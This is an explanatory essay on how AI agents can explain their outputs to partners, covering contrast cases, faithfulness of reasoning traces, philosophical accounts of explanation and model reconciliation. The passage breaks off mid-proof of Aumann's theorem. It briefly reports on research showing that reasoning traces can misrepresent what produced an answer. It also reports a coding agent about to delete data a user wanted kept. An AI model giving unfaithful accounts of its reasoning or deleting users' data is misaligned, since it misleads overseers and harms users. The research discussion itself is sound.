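# Explaining AI outputs in open-ended tasks: who chooses the context, and whether a partner needs the reasoning or only the beliefs

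## Two questions about explaining an AI's output to a partner

Explainable AI research tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The first explainable systems, built in the 1970s and 1980s, were expert systems, programs that reasoned with hand-written rules. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) recount in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that the designers of these systems mostly wanted them to put their current goals and strategies into words. Modern neural networks learn from data and contain no such rules, so researchers have built methods that work out afterwards what drove an output. Most of these methods explain a single prediction, but AI systems now also work for hours on software or research with a partner, a person or another AI system that acts on what they say. Explaining an output to a partner raises two questions: who chooses the context from which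 the explanation starts, and whether the partner needs the reasoning behind the output or only the beliefs, goals and intentions that bear on the joint work.

Suppose an AI coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files by itself, has been working for six hours. It now advises its human partner to postpone tonight's database migration, which would move stored records into a new structure, and the partner asks why.

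No method can answer "Why postpone?" yet, because the question leaves too much unspecified. The advice runs to several sentences, and the partner may be asking about the recommendation to wait or about the size of the risk. The question also doesn't specify the alternative to postponing, which philosophers call the contrast case. The age of the last backup explains why the agent prefers waiting to migrating tonight as things stand, but not why it didn't propose making a new backup and then going ahead. Six hours of work left thousands of log lines, of which perhaps a dozen matter, and which dozen depends on the alternative the partner has in mind. The explanation also depends on who is listening. The engineer who will start the migration may know the backup schedule by heart, while a manager who has promised customers the new system by morning may need to hear what a backup is for.

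The explanation context is everything that must be in place before an explanation starts: the question, the contrast case, the data, the part of the output to explain, the vocabulary and the listener. The partner can choose this context, a designer can build it into an explanation tool months earlier, or the agent can guess it on the spot. The finished explanation may not show which of these happened.

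### Four things the agent could hand over

Even with the context settled, the agent could give its partner any of four things.

| What the agent hands over | In the migration case | What the partner can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict with a confidence | Postpone; 80% chance that records would be lost | Weigh the risk against the cost of waiting |
| Supporting beliefs | The last full backup is two days old; one table has changed since | Compare each belief with the facts and correct it |
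| Argument | The steps from those beliefs, and any others it needs, to the advice | Test whether the advice follows |
| Process record | What in the six hours of work actually produced the advice | Find the source of an error, or predict the next one |

The verdict is enough for a partner who only has to decide whether to take the risk tonight, provided the 80% is calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that roughly 70% of the outcomes to which a forecaster gives 70% should come true (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*). But a partner who sees only the number can't correct the beliefs behind it. If the partner made a full backup by hand an hour ago, the agent's belief about the backup is false, and the partner will catch the mistake at once if shown that belief.

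The two supporting beliefs are not enough to reach 80% on their own. An old backup does harm only if the migration fails and nothing else can restore the changed table. An argument has to supply those steps, and the partner can then test each one. A process record instead describes how the agent arrived at its advice. Perhaps the agent gave its advice because an early instruction told it to protect customer data no matter what, and it would have given the same advice with a backup five minutes old. The argument about the backup would still be a good argument for waiting tonight, but a poor basis for predicting what the agent will advise next month.

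Researchers have long distinguished an argument from a process record. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) observed that explanations at the time were little more than traces of detailed problem-solving steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. They argued that an effective explanation for users often has to depart deliberately from the actual line of reasoning, reorganising it substantially and adding information to support the result.

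"Belief states only" is therefore an ambiguous proposal. A belief state is what a system treats as true and how confidently, with no claim that the system is conscious. The proposal can mean sharing the verdict with its confidence, or sharing the verdict together with the supporting beliefs. "Reasoning" is also ambiguous, since it can mean an argument that the partner can check or a record of what produced the advice. Much of the disagreement over what partners need comes from these ambiguities. Sharing beliefs and sharing reasoning may differ by only a few linking steps if the beliefs include the one about the backup and the reasoning is an argument. They differ greatly if one means a bare 80% and the other means a full account of six hours of computation. The objection that nobody can verify a process record doesn't apply to arguments, because the partner can check an argument against the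 state of the database without access to the agent's internals.

Much of the case for sharing beliefs, goals and intentions comes from research on teams. Mueller and colleagues summarise a set of rules for "team players", human or machine. The central rule is that team members should be able to predict one another's actions. An agent should signal its status and intentions, model those of its teammates, and help to maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that the team shares. None of this requires the agent to show how it reached a conclusion. But under the same rules, each agent should also take part in joint problem solving and replanning, and it is hard to see how a team would replan without exchanging arguments.

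*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes related distinctions for machines. It describes three kinds of log: one records a system's beliefs and desires over time, another also records which of them led to which, and a third records the underlying mechanisms.

### Activations, traces and faithfulness

A language model writes one token, a word or a piece of a word, at a time. For each token the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and a complete process record would show how those numbers led to the text. People can't interpret activations just by reading them. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to extract one chosen property from the activations, such as whether the network represents the backup as out of date. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but to test whether the network used it, researchers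 alter the activations and see whether the output changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this research, place its methods on a scale from correlation to cause. Probes are usually near the correlational end. Research on circuits, subsets of a network's components that researchers credit with carrying out one behaviour, aims at the causal end, though Barez, Wu and colleagues warn that a circuit may capture only part of the underlying computation.

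A partner usually sees a reasoning trace, the text that a language model writes before its answer. A trace reads like an argument, which may be sound. It also looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but even a sound argument may not be an accurate record. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) separate these questions in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They test whether a trace validly derives its answer, and add that an invalid trace does not prove the absence of useful reasoning inside the model. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that a readable trace does not reliably reveal which of its steps affected the answer.

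An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes the two and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Researchers use proxies to measure faithfulness because nobody observes the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions, so conclusions drawn from them can vary with the task and the model.

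How much faithfulness matters depends on what the agent gives its partner. A record of the agent's process is worthless if it is unfaithful. But an argument for postponing the migration can be correct even if it doesn't reflect how the agent reached that conclusion, and a partner who has checked every step can act on it.

### Closed and open-ended tasks

Suppose an AI system labels a photograph as a cat. The input is a fixed grid of pixels and the possible outputs are a list of labels, so the contrast case comes from the list ("why cat and not dog?") and all the data is in the picture. The designer of an explanation method still has to make choices, but can make them once for all photographs. In an open-ended task, nobody can list the possible outputs and relevant facts in advance. The six hours before the migration are an example, because the agent could have advised almost anything, and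 a relevant fact might be in a log, an old message or the partner's head.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses symbols to contrast a single prediction with an agent's run. A prediction has the form *y = f(x)*, with one output for one input. A run is a sequence (*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *s*ₜ) of internal states *s*, actions *a* and observations *o*, and success or failure is a property of the whole sequence. Attribution methods score each part of an input by its influence on the output, a task that is well defined for a single prediction. For an agent, the corresponding question is why it took a particular action at a particular point. The scores mean little there until someone supplies the actions that were available and the state in which the agent chose (its memory, its tools and the evidence it had retrieved).

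Their experiments support this. On an ordinary classification task, attribution methods ranked the input features stably, with a rank correlation of 0.86. On two benchmarks for agents, the same methods could identify which general kinds of behaviour were associated with success, but not reliably what had gone wrong in a particular failed run. A language model that checked each run's log against a list of behavioural rules did better at this. It found, for example, that failure to keep track of the current state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, though this association does not establish that poor tracking caused the failures. Chaduvula and colleagues also wrote their rules beforehand, which works only when someone can foresee how a task may go wrong, and such a task is still fairly closed even if it is long.

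The same difficulty is greater for methods that look inside the network. Barez and colleagues report that most current techniques for finding circuits identify the computation behind one specific token, and that it remains hard to summarise the computation behind behaviour that spans many tokens. The advice to postpone the migration is dozens of tokens long and depends on everything the agent has done since the afternoon.

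Sometimes the relevant context can be identified only afterwards. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, collected real programming sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. They cut each record just before the objection and asked other models to find the decision that the user should check. In one example, an agent is cleaning up at the end of a session and is about to delete saved data that the user wanted to keep. The evidence for such decisions is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files, and the user's later objection showed which lines mattered.

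### Partners over weeks and months

Context is harder still to choose when the work goes on for months. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) ask what would make an AI system a "thought partner" rather than a tool. They require of a thought partner that it understand the person, that the person understand it, and that both understand the world well enough to share common ground. In their example, a good programming partner knows the programming language and also works out its fellow programmer's goal and what that programmer does and does not know.

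Explanation involves more than the second demand, because an agent that has no idea what its partner already knows cannot decide whether to mention the backup. It needs theory of mind, which *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020) defines as the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and goals to oneself and others. Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues want the agent to hold an explicit model of the person, which they note must change as new facts arrive and as the person's expertise, beliefs and needs develop.

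Existing models of partners fall well short of that. *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, a later article by Collins, Wong and colleagues, reviews what cognitive science can formalise. Its models of other minds cover a limited set of beliefs and goals over a short time. Its models of communication mostly pick from predefined phrases, whereas long-term collaborators invent their own vocabulary. Its models of joint action usually aim to finish one shared task as fast as possible. In real collaborations, "anything might come up at any time", including considerations that neither side foresaw.

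Both questions get harder as a result. If the agent's model of its partner doesn't account for a promise made to a customer last spring, the agent will not select the log lines relevant to that promise, however well it explains the lines it does select. Sharing only the beliefs that bear on the joint work is sensible when the agent knows what that work involves, but otherwise the agent may leave out a belief its partner later needs. A fuller argument or record gives the partner a better chance of noticing the omission, but also much more to read.

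Collins, Wong and colleagues favour the partial answer that people make do with small theories. People build these on demand, with just enough detail for the situation at hand, and revise them. An AI partner might do the same. It would then choose the context when the question comes up, which is better than fixing it months earlier, but it would still need some way to decide what seems relevant.

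Other researchers want to supply the missing goals directly. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems usually lack information about why a person is pursuing a task. They propose that the system maintain an explicit record of goals, partly stated by the person and partly inferred. Inferring goals without a fixed list has begun to work on a small scale. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) combines a person's ambiguous instructions with their observed actions. This did significantly better than either source alone in cooking tasks with open-ended goals, though a kitchen is more predictable than a company's software.

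*Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) points out that people and AI systems can agree on their goals and on the current state of the task but still differ over what the AI should do next. For example, the agent and its partner may both know that the backup is old and both want to lose no records, but the partner assumes that the agent will now make a new backup, while the agent intends to wait for permission. A list of the agent's beliefs would not reveal this difference, so the agent also has to share its intentions.

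### Kinds of evidence

Philosophical arguments can establish whether an explanation is possible at all without a chosen context. Formal models calculate what a particular listener needs to be told. One family of these models, model reconciliation, looks for the smallest correction to the listener's understanding that would make a plan seem sensible. These results apply to listeners who fit the models' definitions. Computational tests keep the AI system the same, change the context and measure how much the explanation changes. They show whether the explanation depends on the choice of context, but not which choice was right. When a method selects the context itself, researchers can score its choice against an answer key, though the score is only as reliable as the key.

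Researchers can measure a language model's activations to test whether a belief is present, and intervene on them to test whether it influenced the output. These methods do not show whether a partner would benefit from knowing the belief, which requires experiments in which some participants receive reasoning and others receive only an answer or a set of beliefs. Such experiments can measure how well the pair performs and whether people rely on the system appropriately, accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Surveys and workplace observation can show what people ask for in tasks that researchers did not design, but people sometimes ask for explanations that do not improve their decisions.

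## Philosophical arguments that every explanation depends on context

The best-known argument that no explanation is free of context comes from van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980). Van Fraassen borrows the example of a fatal car crash. A physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a town planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. All four can be right, but van Fraassen denies that they add up to one complete explanation. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and says that a clear view could have prevented the crash. The carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and says that better brakes could have prevented it. These two explanations cannot be combined because a single comparison cannot both hold the brakes fixed and vary them.

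### The parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and represents the question as a triple:

*Q* = ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩

*P* is the topic, the fact that somebody wants explained. *X* is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes *P*. *R* is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of thing counts as an answer, such as an earlier event, a motive or a function. Someone who answers "because *A*" claims that *P* is true, that the other members of *X* are false, that *A* is true, and that *A* bears *R* to *P* and *X*.

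The words of a question often settle only its topic. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean "Why did he eat it rather than hand it back?" or "Why did he eat the apple rather than some other fruit?", and "because he was hungry" answers only the first. The relevance relation can change even when the contrast stays the same. A father who asks why the porch light is on usually wants to hear that the family is expecting company. If his son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb, the son is being cheeky. But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, that reply is the right one.

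Some contrasts leave a question with no answer. Van Fraassen imagines a mayor with paresis, a late complication that only some people with untreated syphilis develop. His mother asks why he has it when his brothers don't, and the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if everyone at his country club also has untreated syphilis, a doctor can't explain why he has paresis when the other members don't.

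Van Fraassen argues that explanation would depend on context even for a being who knew everything. If that being had no particular interests, no why-question would ever arise for it. It would have the information to answer any question, but that information is not itself an explanation. Similarly, a perfect record of an AI agent's computation would contain the material for every answer about the agent's advice, but the agent's partner would still have to ask a specific question.

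Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen has no adequate way to restrict the relevance relation, so almost any truth could explain any other for someone with odd enough interests. His definition is indeed broad enough that, when he discusses why an electrical conductor warped, he counts even a witch's spell as the right kind of answer to one version of the question. People weed out bad answers later, by judging them against the theories they accept, and he holds that context may select only among factors that science already counts as relevant. On this view, choosing a context means choosing which correct answer to look for, and it cannot make a false answer true.

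*What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) rejects the thesis that the truth of an explanatory sentence depends on a relevance relation and a contrast that the context selects. A reader can accept that criticism and still hold the weaker claim that somebody has to choose which of many true explanations to give.

### One famine, two explanations

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton discusses a famine in India that a peasant blames on drought and a World Health Organization official blames on the government's failure to store food. A simple set of facts makes both right.

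| Place and year | Drought | Food reserves | Famine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India, this year | Yes | No | Yes |
| India, an earlier year | No | No | No |
| Another country, this year | Yes | Yes | No |

The drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in the earlier year, because the reserves were missing both times. Both countries had a drought, so the missing reserves explain why India has a famine and the other country doesn't. Both are real causes of the same famine, but each is the answer to only one of the two questions.

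Lipton concludes from such cases that explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires citing a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. He prefers this condition to one proposed by the philosopher David Lewis, which requires a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the alternative. Lewis's example was his visit to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979, which he explained by Monash's invitation. Lipton points out that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would no longer explain the choice, although it would still meet Lewis's condition.

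A contrast also fixes part of a question's context without anyone having to list it, which matters a great deal for open-ended work. When people ask why there was a famine, they want to know what would have been different if there had been none, and too many things might have been. Comparing India with another country in drought narrows this down, because the comparison holds fixed everything the two countries share. Lipton notes that it does so even when nobody knows all the similarities. In the migration case, a partner who asks why the agent wants to wait tonight when it let last week's migration go ahead fixes much of the context in a few words.

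Lipton leaves open how to handle contrasts that have no second actual case. If we ask why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, there is no other thermometer whose history could lack the cause. Another open problem is that real cases usually differ in several ways at once, and some of these differences have opposing effects. Tonight's migration and last week's may differ in a hundred log entries, so the partner's contrast narrows the search but doesn't finish it. Later experiments show that computational explanation methods are also sensitive to the contrast case.

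### Explanations that depend on the listener's beliefs

Two people can ask the same question with the same contrast and still need different answers, because they know different things. Gärdenfors (1980), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, argued that people must judge an explanation relative to a "knowledge situation", and that it should raise the listener's degree of belief in what it explains. The second requirement is hard to meet, because someone who asks why David has the flu already knows that he has it, so nothing can make it more probable to them.

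Gärdenfors's solution is to go back to what the listener would believe without knowing about the flu, changing as few other beliefs as possible. Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, a paper from the 1990s that went online later, set out the definition he reached in 1988. If Pr stands for the listener's present probabilities and Pr⁻ for the probabilities after this step back, then *X* explains *E* to the listener when

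Pr⁻(*E* | *X*) > Pr⁻(*E*)  and  Pr(*X*) < 1.

The first condition means that *X* makes *E* less surprising, and the second that the listener doesn't already know *X*. In Gärdenfors's example, Mr Johansson has lung cancer. A stranger who knows nothing about asbestos needs to be told that Mr Johansson worked for many years in asbestos manufacturing and that 70% of people who work with asbestos develop lung cancer (an invented figure). A close friend who knows his job needs only the statistic, and a specialist who has never met him needs only his work history.

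Van Fraassen instead tests whether an answer favours the topic over its rivals, which it can do even while making the topic less probable. He imagines a thousand possible events, ten of which start with a probability of 9.9% each. One of the ten happens. Given the answer *A*, that event had a probability of 9%, and every other event about 0.1%. *A* lowers the event's probability slightly, so it fails Gärdenfors's first condition, but it singles the event out from nine others that had been just as likely. Van Fraassen's test seems better suited to a partner who wonders why an agent chose one plan over nine equally plausible ones.

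Chajewska and Halpern also found that Gärdenfors's definition accepts "David has the flu and the coin landed heads" as an excellent explanation of why David has the flu, since the statement makes the flu certain. A designer can block this by restricting the vocabulary, for instance by allowing only diseases to explain symptoms. But that restriction is another choice of context, and Chajewska and Halpern point out that the designer must then explain where it comes from.

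They also distinguished explaining a fact from explaining a belief, which they thought nobody had done before. Wet grass in the morning explains why someone believes that it rained, but not why it rained. Lipton also kept the two apart in *Contrastive Explanation*, where he notes that a star's speed of recession explains the red-shift in its light, even though the red-shift is an essential part of the evidence for that speed. The distinction also applies to questions put to an AI agent. The answer to "Why is the backup so old?" might be that somebody switched off the nightly job, while the answer to "Why do you think the backup is old?" is that the agent read the date in a log. A partner who asks only "Why the old backup?" could mean either.

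Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith dropped the probabilities and defined explanation through changes of belief. In *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, a statement *α* explains *β* to agent *i* if, once *i* has revised their beliefs to take in *α*, *i* believes *β* and does not believe a contradiction:

**e** ⊨ [*α*]ᵢ (Bᵢ*β* ∧ ¬Bᵢ⊥)

Here **e** stands for the belief states of all the agents, and ⊨ means the formula after it is true of those states. [*α*]ᵢ means "after *i* revises by *α*", Bᵢ means "*i* believes that", and ⊥ is a contradiction.

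In their example, Mary, Bob and Tom share a house with a hole in the roof, and the floor is wet after a night of rain. All three believe that rain together with a hole in the roof makes the floor wet. Bob knows about the hole but slept in a windowless room and missed the rain, so Mary tells him that it rained. Tom noticed the rain but was away when the others found the hole, so she tells him about the hole. The rain explains the wet floor to Bob but not to Tom, who already knew it had rained but had no reason to expect a wet floor without knowing about the hole.

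In the formal version, Bob starts out believing that it did not rain. An older logical definition requires an explanation to be consistent with what the listener already believes, so it would rule out what Mary tells him. A definition based on belief revision allows Bob to give up his mistaken belief. This matters for work with a partner, where the useful explanation is often the one that corrects somebody.

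However, the definition does not require *α* to be true or to be a cause. Mary could satisfy it by citing an imaginary burst pipe, or just by assuring Bob that the floor is wet. Shvo and colleagues deal with the quality of explanations separately. They also stress that Mary acts on her own beliefs about what her housemates believe, so her explanation may fail if she is wrong about Bob. Model reconciliation applies a similar idea to plans.

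A system needs some way to find out what its listener believes. Chajewska and Halpern avoided this problem by assuming that the user knows whatever the system knows, which they admitted was unrealistic. Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, propose a way to estimate the listener's beliefs from past interactions. In their example, a household robot puts a birthday cake on the patio and its user asks why. The robot chose the patio because the icing must stay cool, the cake is too big for the fridge and the patio is cool today. The user probably expected the cake to be somewhere else but hasn't said where. The robot could ask or try to predict the place the user had in mind.

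Spillner and colleagues suggest that the robot instead track how much support each fact and rule has from its dealings with this user. A fact or rule gains support if the user stated it, saw it, or raised no objection when the robot acted on it. The robot then reports the fact or rule in its reasoning that has the least support, since that is the most likely to be outside their common ground. If nothing suggests that the user knows how cool the patio is, the robot mentions the temperature, and it doesn't need to identify the place the user had in mind.

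This rule is appealing for a kitchen. Spillner and colleagues designed it for systems that reason with explicit facts and rules, and they did not test it on users. They acknowledge that several items may have no support. After a coding agent had worked alone for six hours, almost everything it had learned would have no support, and the rule could not rank the thousands of candidates.

### From needing a context to listing it in advance

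Designers can sometimes list the context beforehand. In *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, Dominik and Drechsler (2026) generate explanations from scenarios that developers write, each with a starting state, a triggering action and an expected result. They apply the method to exceptions in a computer processor, which occur when it interrupts its normal work to handle an error or a special request. The method can't explain behaviour that no scenario covers. This limit is tolerable for a processor, because its designers can specify its exceptions, but severe for an agent that might do almost anything.

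The argument that open-ended tasks defeat such lists draws on the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a narrow version in 1969. To state in logic what an action changes, they also had to state everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers broadened this into the question of how a reasoner can know what is relevant without checking everything. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with three robots, each of which must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The first pulls out the wagon carrying the battery but never considers that the bomb is on the same wagon. The second works out the consequences of its actions, and the bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it stays outside the room listing the ones to ignore.

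Van Fraassen ran into the same difficulty in his own theory. People who judge how well an answer favours the topic already know that the topic is true, so they have to set part of their knowledge aside and reason from the rest. He wrote of how they select the part to use, "Neither the other authors nor I can say much about it."

The argument about open-ended tasks is that every explanation needs a context, and nobody can complete that context beforehand because nobody can list the relevant facts beforehand. This is sound, but a designer who can't write the list may still be able to build a procedure that selects the context once somebody asks a question. Lipton's contrasts show that a context can be definite even if nobody has listed what is in it.

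The argument that every explanation depends on context does not show that a person must supply the context. People face the frame problem too, and nobody gives them a list of what matters. They manage with the small, improvised theories that Collins, Wong and colleagues describe. Van Fraassen similarly says that scientists in practice work with many "mini-theories". A physiologist, for example, does not correct calculations for relativity. If people can find a context this way, the philosophical argument gives no reason why a machine could not. Only experiments can show whether any machine does it well.

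The partner and the agent may also each be the right one to choose different parts of the context. Only the partner knows which alternative they had in mind, so the agent must ask or guess. But the agent has read the logs, so it may be better able than the partner to find the entries that separate that alternative from what it advised. Sometimes the partner doesn't know there is anything to ask about, for example when the agent is about to delete a file they assume is safe. In Shvo and colleagues' approach, the explainer simulates the listener's beliefs and looks for discrepancies that call for an explanation, even if the listener has asked nothing.

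### Whether a black-box model has reasons to give

When someone asks a colleague why she made a decision, they often want to know her reasons, meaning the considerations she thought counted in favour of it. Philosophers disagree about whether explanations of black-box models, whose workings people can't interpret directly, can ever provide reasons in this sense. Zerilli holds that they can, as do Baum and colleagues, but Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that they can't.

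Baum and colleagues argue that a person who approves an AI system's recommendation is responsible for the decision, and can answer for it properly only with an explanation of the recommendation. Reasons are especially useful here because the person can weigh them against their own. A loan officer can weigh "the applicant's income is unstable" but can do little with a table of numerical influences. Zerilli defends explanations that people can understand over complete accounts of a network's computation. The strongest support for such explanations is how people explain one another. We accept that a colleague postponed the migration because she thought the backup was old, without asking for a record of her brain activity. If describing a model by its beliefs and aims predicts its behaviour equally well, it seems arbitrary to demand more of the model.

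Graff argues that black-box models do not fit either of two families of views about what it is to act for a reason. On the first, reasons are causes or dispositions inside the decision-maker, and must include an attitude that something counts in favour of the decision. Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's internal states could ground such an attitude. On the second, giving someone's reasons means interpreting that person so that the decision looks good from their own point of view. The interpreter must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs, and must be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision seemed worth making. Graff concludes that black-box models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions, and that the methods are better described as offering causal explanations. Talk of reasons could lead users to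 expect too much and to over-rely on the system.

Graff's argument is strong against explanations of classifiers. A heat map of the influential pixels in a photograph doesn't show what seemed good about calling the animal a cat. An agent built on a language model is a harder case, because it can state its aims and answer questions about why they matter. But Graff asks for accurate answers, and fluent ones may not be accurate. Researchers would need to measure whether such an agent has beliefs that produce its advice.

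A partner who is only deciding whether to migrate tonight doesn't need to settle the dispute, because an old backup is a reason to wait whether or not it was the agent's reason.

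## Formal models of what a partner has to be told

Under Shvo and colleagues' definition, anything that gets the listener to believe the conclusion counts as an explanation, even a false claim that a pipe burst. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal, apply a stricter test. An explanation of a plan has to make the plan look like the best one available, and it may contain only what the system itself takes to be true. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues turned this test into a search that a computer can carry out.

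A planning model *M* consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each with a cost, preconditions and effects. Model reconciliation uses two of them. The robot plans with *M*ᴿ, and the person judges the plan with *M*ᴴ, which is what the person believes about the robot's task. Let *C*(*π*, *M*) be the cost of plan *π* under model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) the cost of the cheapest plan under that model. The robot's plan is optimal by its own model, so *C*(*π*, *M*ᴿ) = *C*\*(*M*ᴿ). The plan puzzles the person when

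*C*(*π*, *M*ᴴ) > *C*\*(*M*ᴴ),

because something cheaper seems to have been available. A complete explanation is a set of changes to *M*ᴴ after which the robot's plan is optimal there too. Every change has to bring the person's model closer to the robot's. A minimal explanation is the complete explanation with the fewest changes.

Suppose a robot takes a 9-step route to a storeroom because the door to a 5-step corridor route is locked. The person watching doesn't know that, so in their model the 5-step route is still the shortest. Once they learn that the door is locked, the 9-step route becomes the shortest in their model too. That single fact is a minimal explanation. The person may also wrongly believe that the lights work on the long route, but the robot doesn't need to correct that.

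A minimal explanation can fail when the person learns more. Suppose there is also a 7-step route through the loading bay, which the person believes is closed. The bay has reopened but the lift there is broken, and the person knows neither fact. "The corridor is locked" is still enough to justify the 9-step route, since the person has already ruled out the bay. But if a colleague mentions the next day that the bay is open, the 9-step route looks wasteful again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction of the person's model can undo it. Here a monotonic explanation needs two facts, the locked door and the broken lift, while a full list of the differences between the models has four.

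The short explanation isn't always part of the monotonic one, which still holds as the person learns more. In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, a Fetch robot must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, and tucking in the arm also makes it crouch. A person who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks in its arm. Telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough until they learn that moving also requires crouching and start to expect a separate crouch. The monotonic explanation consists of two different facts, that moving requires crouching and that tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch.

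To test the method, Chakraborti and colleagues simulated the person by deleting random preconditions and effects from standard planning problems. In eight problems where the two models differed in ten ways, the minimal explanations contained one to three facts. In four problems with five differences, they contained four or five, so how much the method shortens an explanation depends on the task. The search slows down quickly as the number of differences grows, because in the worst case it has to consider every subset of them. With three differences it took 2 to 19 seconds, and with ten the slowest search took almost two hours.

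Model reconciliation offers a precise criterion of relevance, which the philosophical accounts lacked. The robot should mention a fact if its plan would not look optimal to its partner without it. Nobody has to list the relevant facts in advance, but someone has to write down both models, including every fact that could turn out to be relevant. That is feasible for a building with three routes. But after six hours of open-ended work, a coding agent and its partner may differ on thousands of points, many of which neither has put into words.

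### When the person's model is unknown

Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the robot knows the person's model and that the model has the same format as its own. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019). They describe a warehouse robot that carries packages to a chute and sometimes makes a detour to its docking station, which puzzles a new employee. The robot goes there to recharge and to have fragile boxes checked. Explaining that the station recharges its battery won't help if the employee believes the battery is full. The robot also can't safely explain only the action that the employee found odd, since the misunderstanding may concern something else, such as which box codes mean "fragile".

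Their solution is to predict the person's reaction without reconstructing the person's beliefs. The designers write a list of messages the robot could send. They show people some of the messages, followed by steps of the robot's behaviour, and ask whether each step makes sense. A simple classifier learns from the answers how each message changes people's reactions. The robot then looks for the set of messages that takes the least effort to communicate and after which every step should make sense. This works if the people who supplied the answers think like the eventual user. Because the list is written beforehand, part of the explanation context is still fixed in advance.

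Even the right fact doesn't help a partner who can't understand the terms it is stated in. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, point out that many modern systems develop internal representations that don't translate directly into human vocabulary. The robot in the corridor can say "locked" only because its designers gave it that concept.

### When the person has the facts but cannot draw the inference

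Chakraborti and colleagues also assumed that the person can plan as well as the robot. Suppose a robot has to deliver parcels to twelve rooms, and the person has the same floor plan as the robot. There are 479,001,600 orders in which to visit the rooms, and the person can't see why the robot's order is the best. Because the two models are identical, the plan is already optimal under the person's model, so the minimal explanation, as defined above, is empty.

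Sreedharan and colleagues (2019) note that a person may be confused because they misunderstand the task, or because they understand it but cannot work out the consequences. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, call the remedy for the second problem inference reconciliation. The planner's method, *A*, leads from the shared problem, Π, to the plan, but the person's own reasoning, *A*ᴴ, does not. The explanation has to supply whatever *A*ᴴ needs to reach the plan.

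Their survey describes several ways to do this. The person can propose a contrast case, such as "Why not visit room 7 first?" The planner then finds the best route that starts with room 7 and shows that it is longer, so the person compares two routes instead of millions. When the task is impossible, the planner can simplify it to a version that is still impossible but easier to follow, and name an intermediate goal that no plan can reach. It can also produce a formal certificate that no solution exists, but these can be so complicated that the survey recommends them for a system's designers, not its users.

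All of these are arguments rather than extra facts about the task, and they don't have to retrace the planner's search. A planner may have discarded the routes through room 7 for reasons that would mean nothing to the person, but the comparison of two lengths would still be correct.

### Agreeing by exchanging probabilities

Model reconciliation assumes the robot is right and computes how to correct the person. In the migration case, however, the partner may have made a backup by hand an hour ago, and then the agent needs correcting. Another line of theory covers two parties who each know something the other doesn't, and how much they can learn from each other by exchanging only their conclusions.

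This work builds on a theorem that Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Two people start with the same prior, meaning that they assign the same probabilities to everything before observing anything. Each then updates on different observations to reach a posterior probability for some event *A*. If these posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Aumann notes that the posteriors become common knowledge if the two people tell them to each other and trust each other.

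The proof takes a few lines. Let *P* be the smallest event that is common knowledge between them. *P* divides into pieces *P*₁, *P*₂, and so on, one for each thing that the first person might have observed. Since it is common knowledge that the first person's posterior is *q*₁, it must be *q*₁ in every piece:

Pr(*A* and *P*ⱼ) = *q*₁ · Pr(*P*ⱼ)

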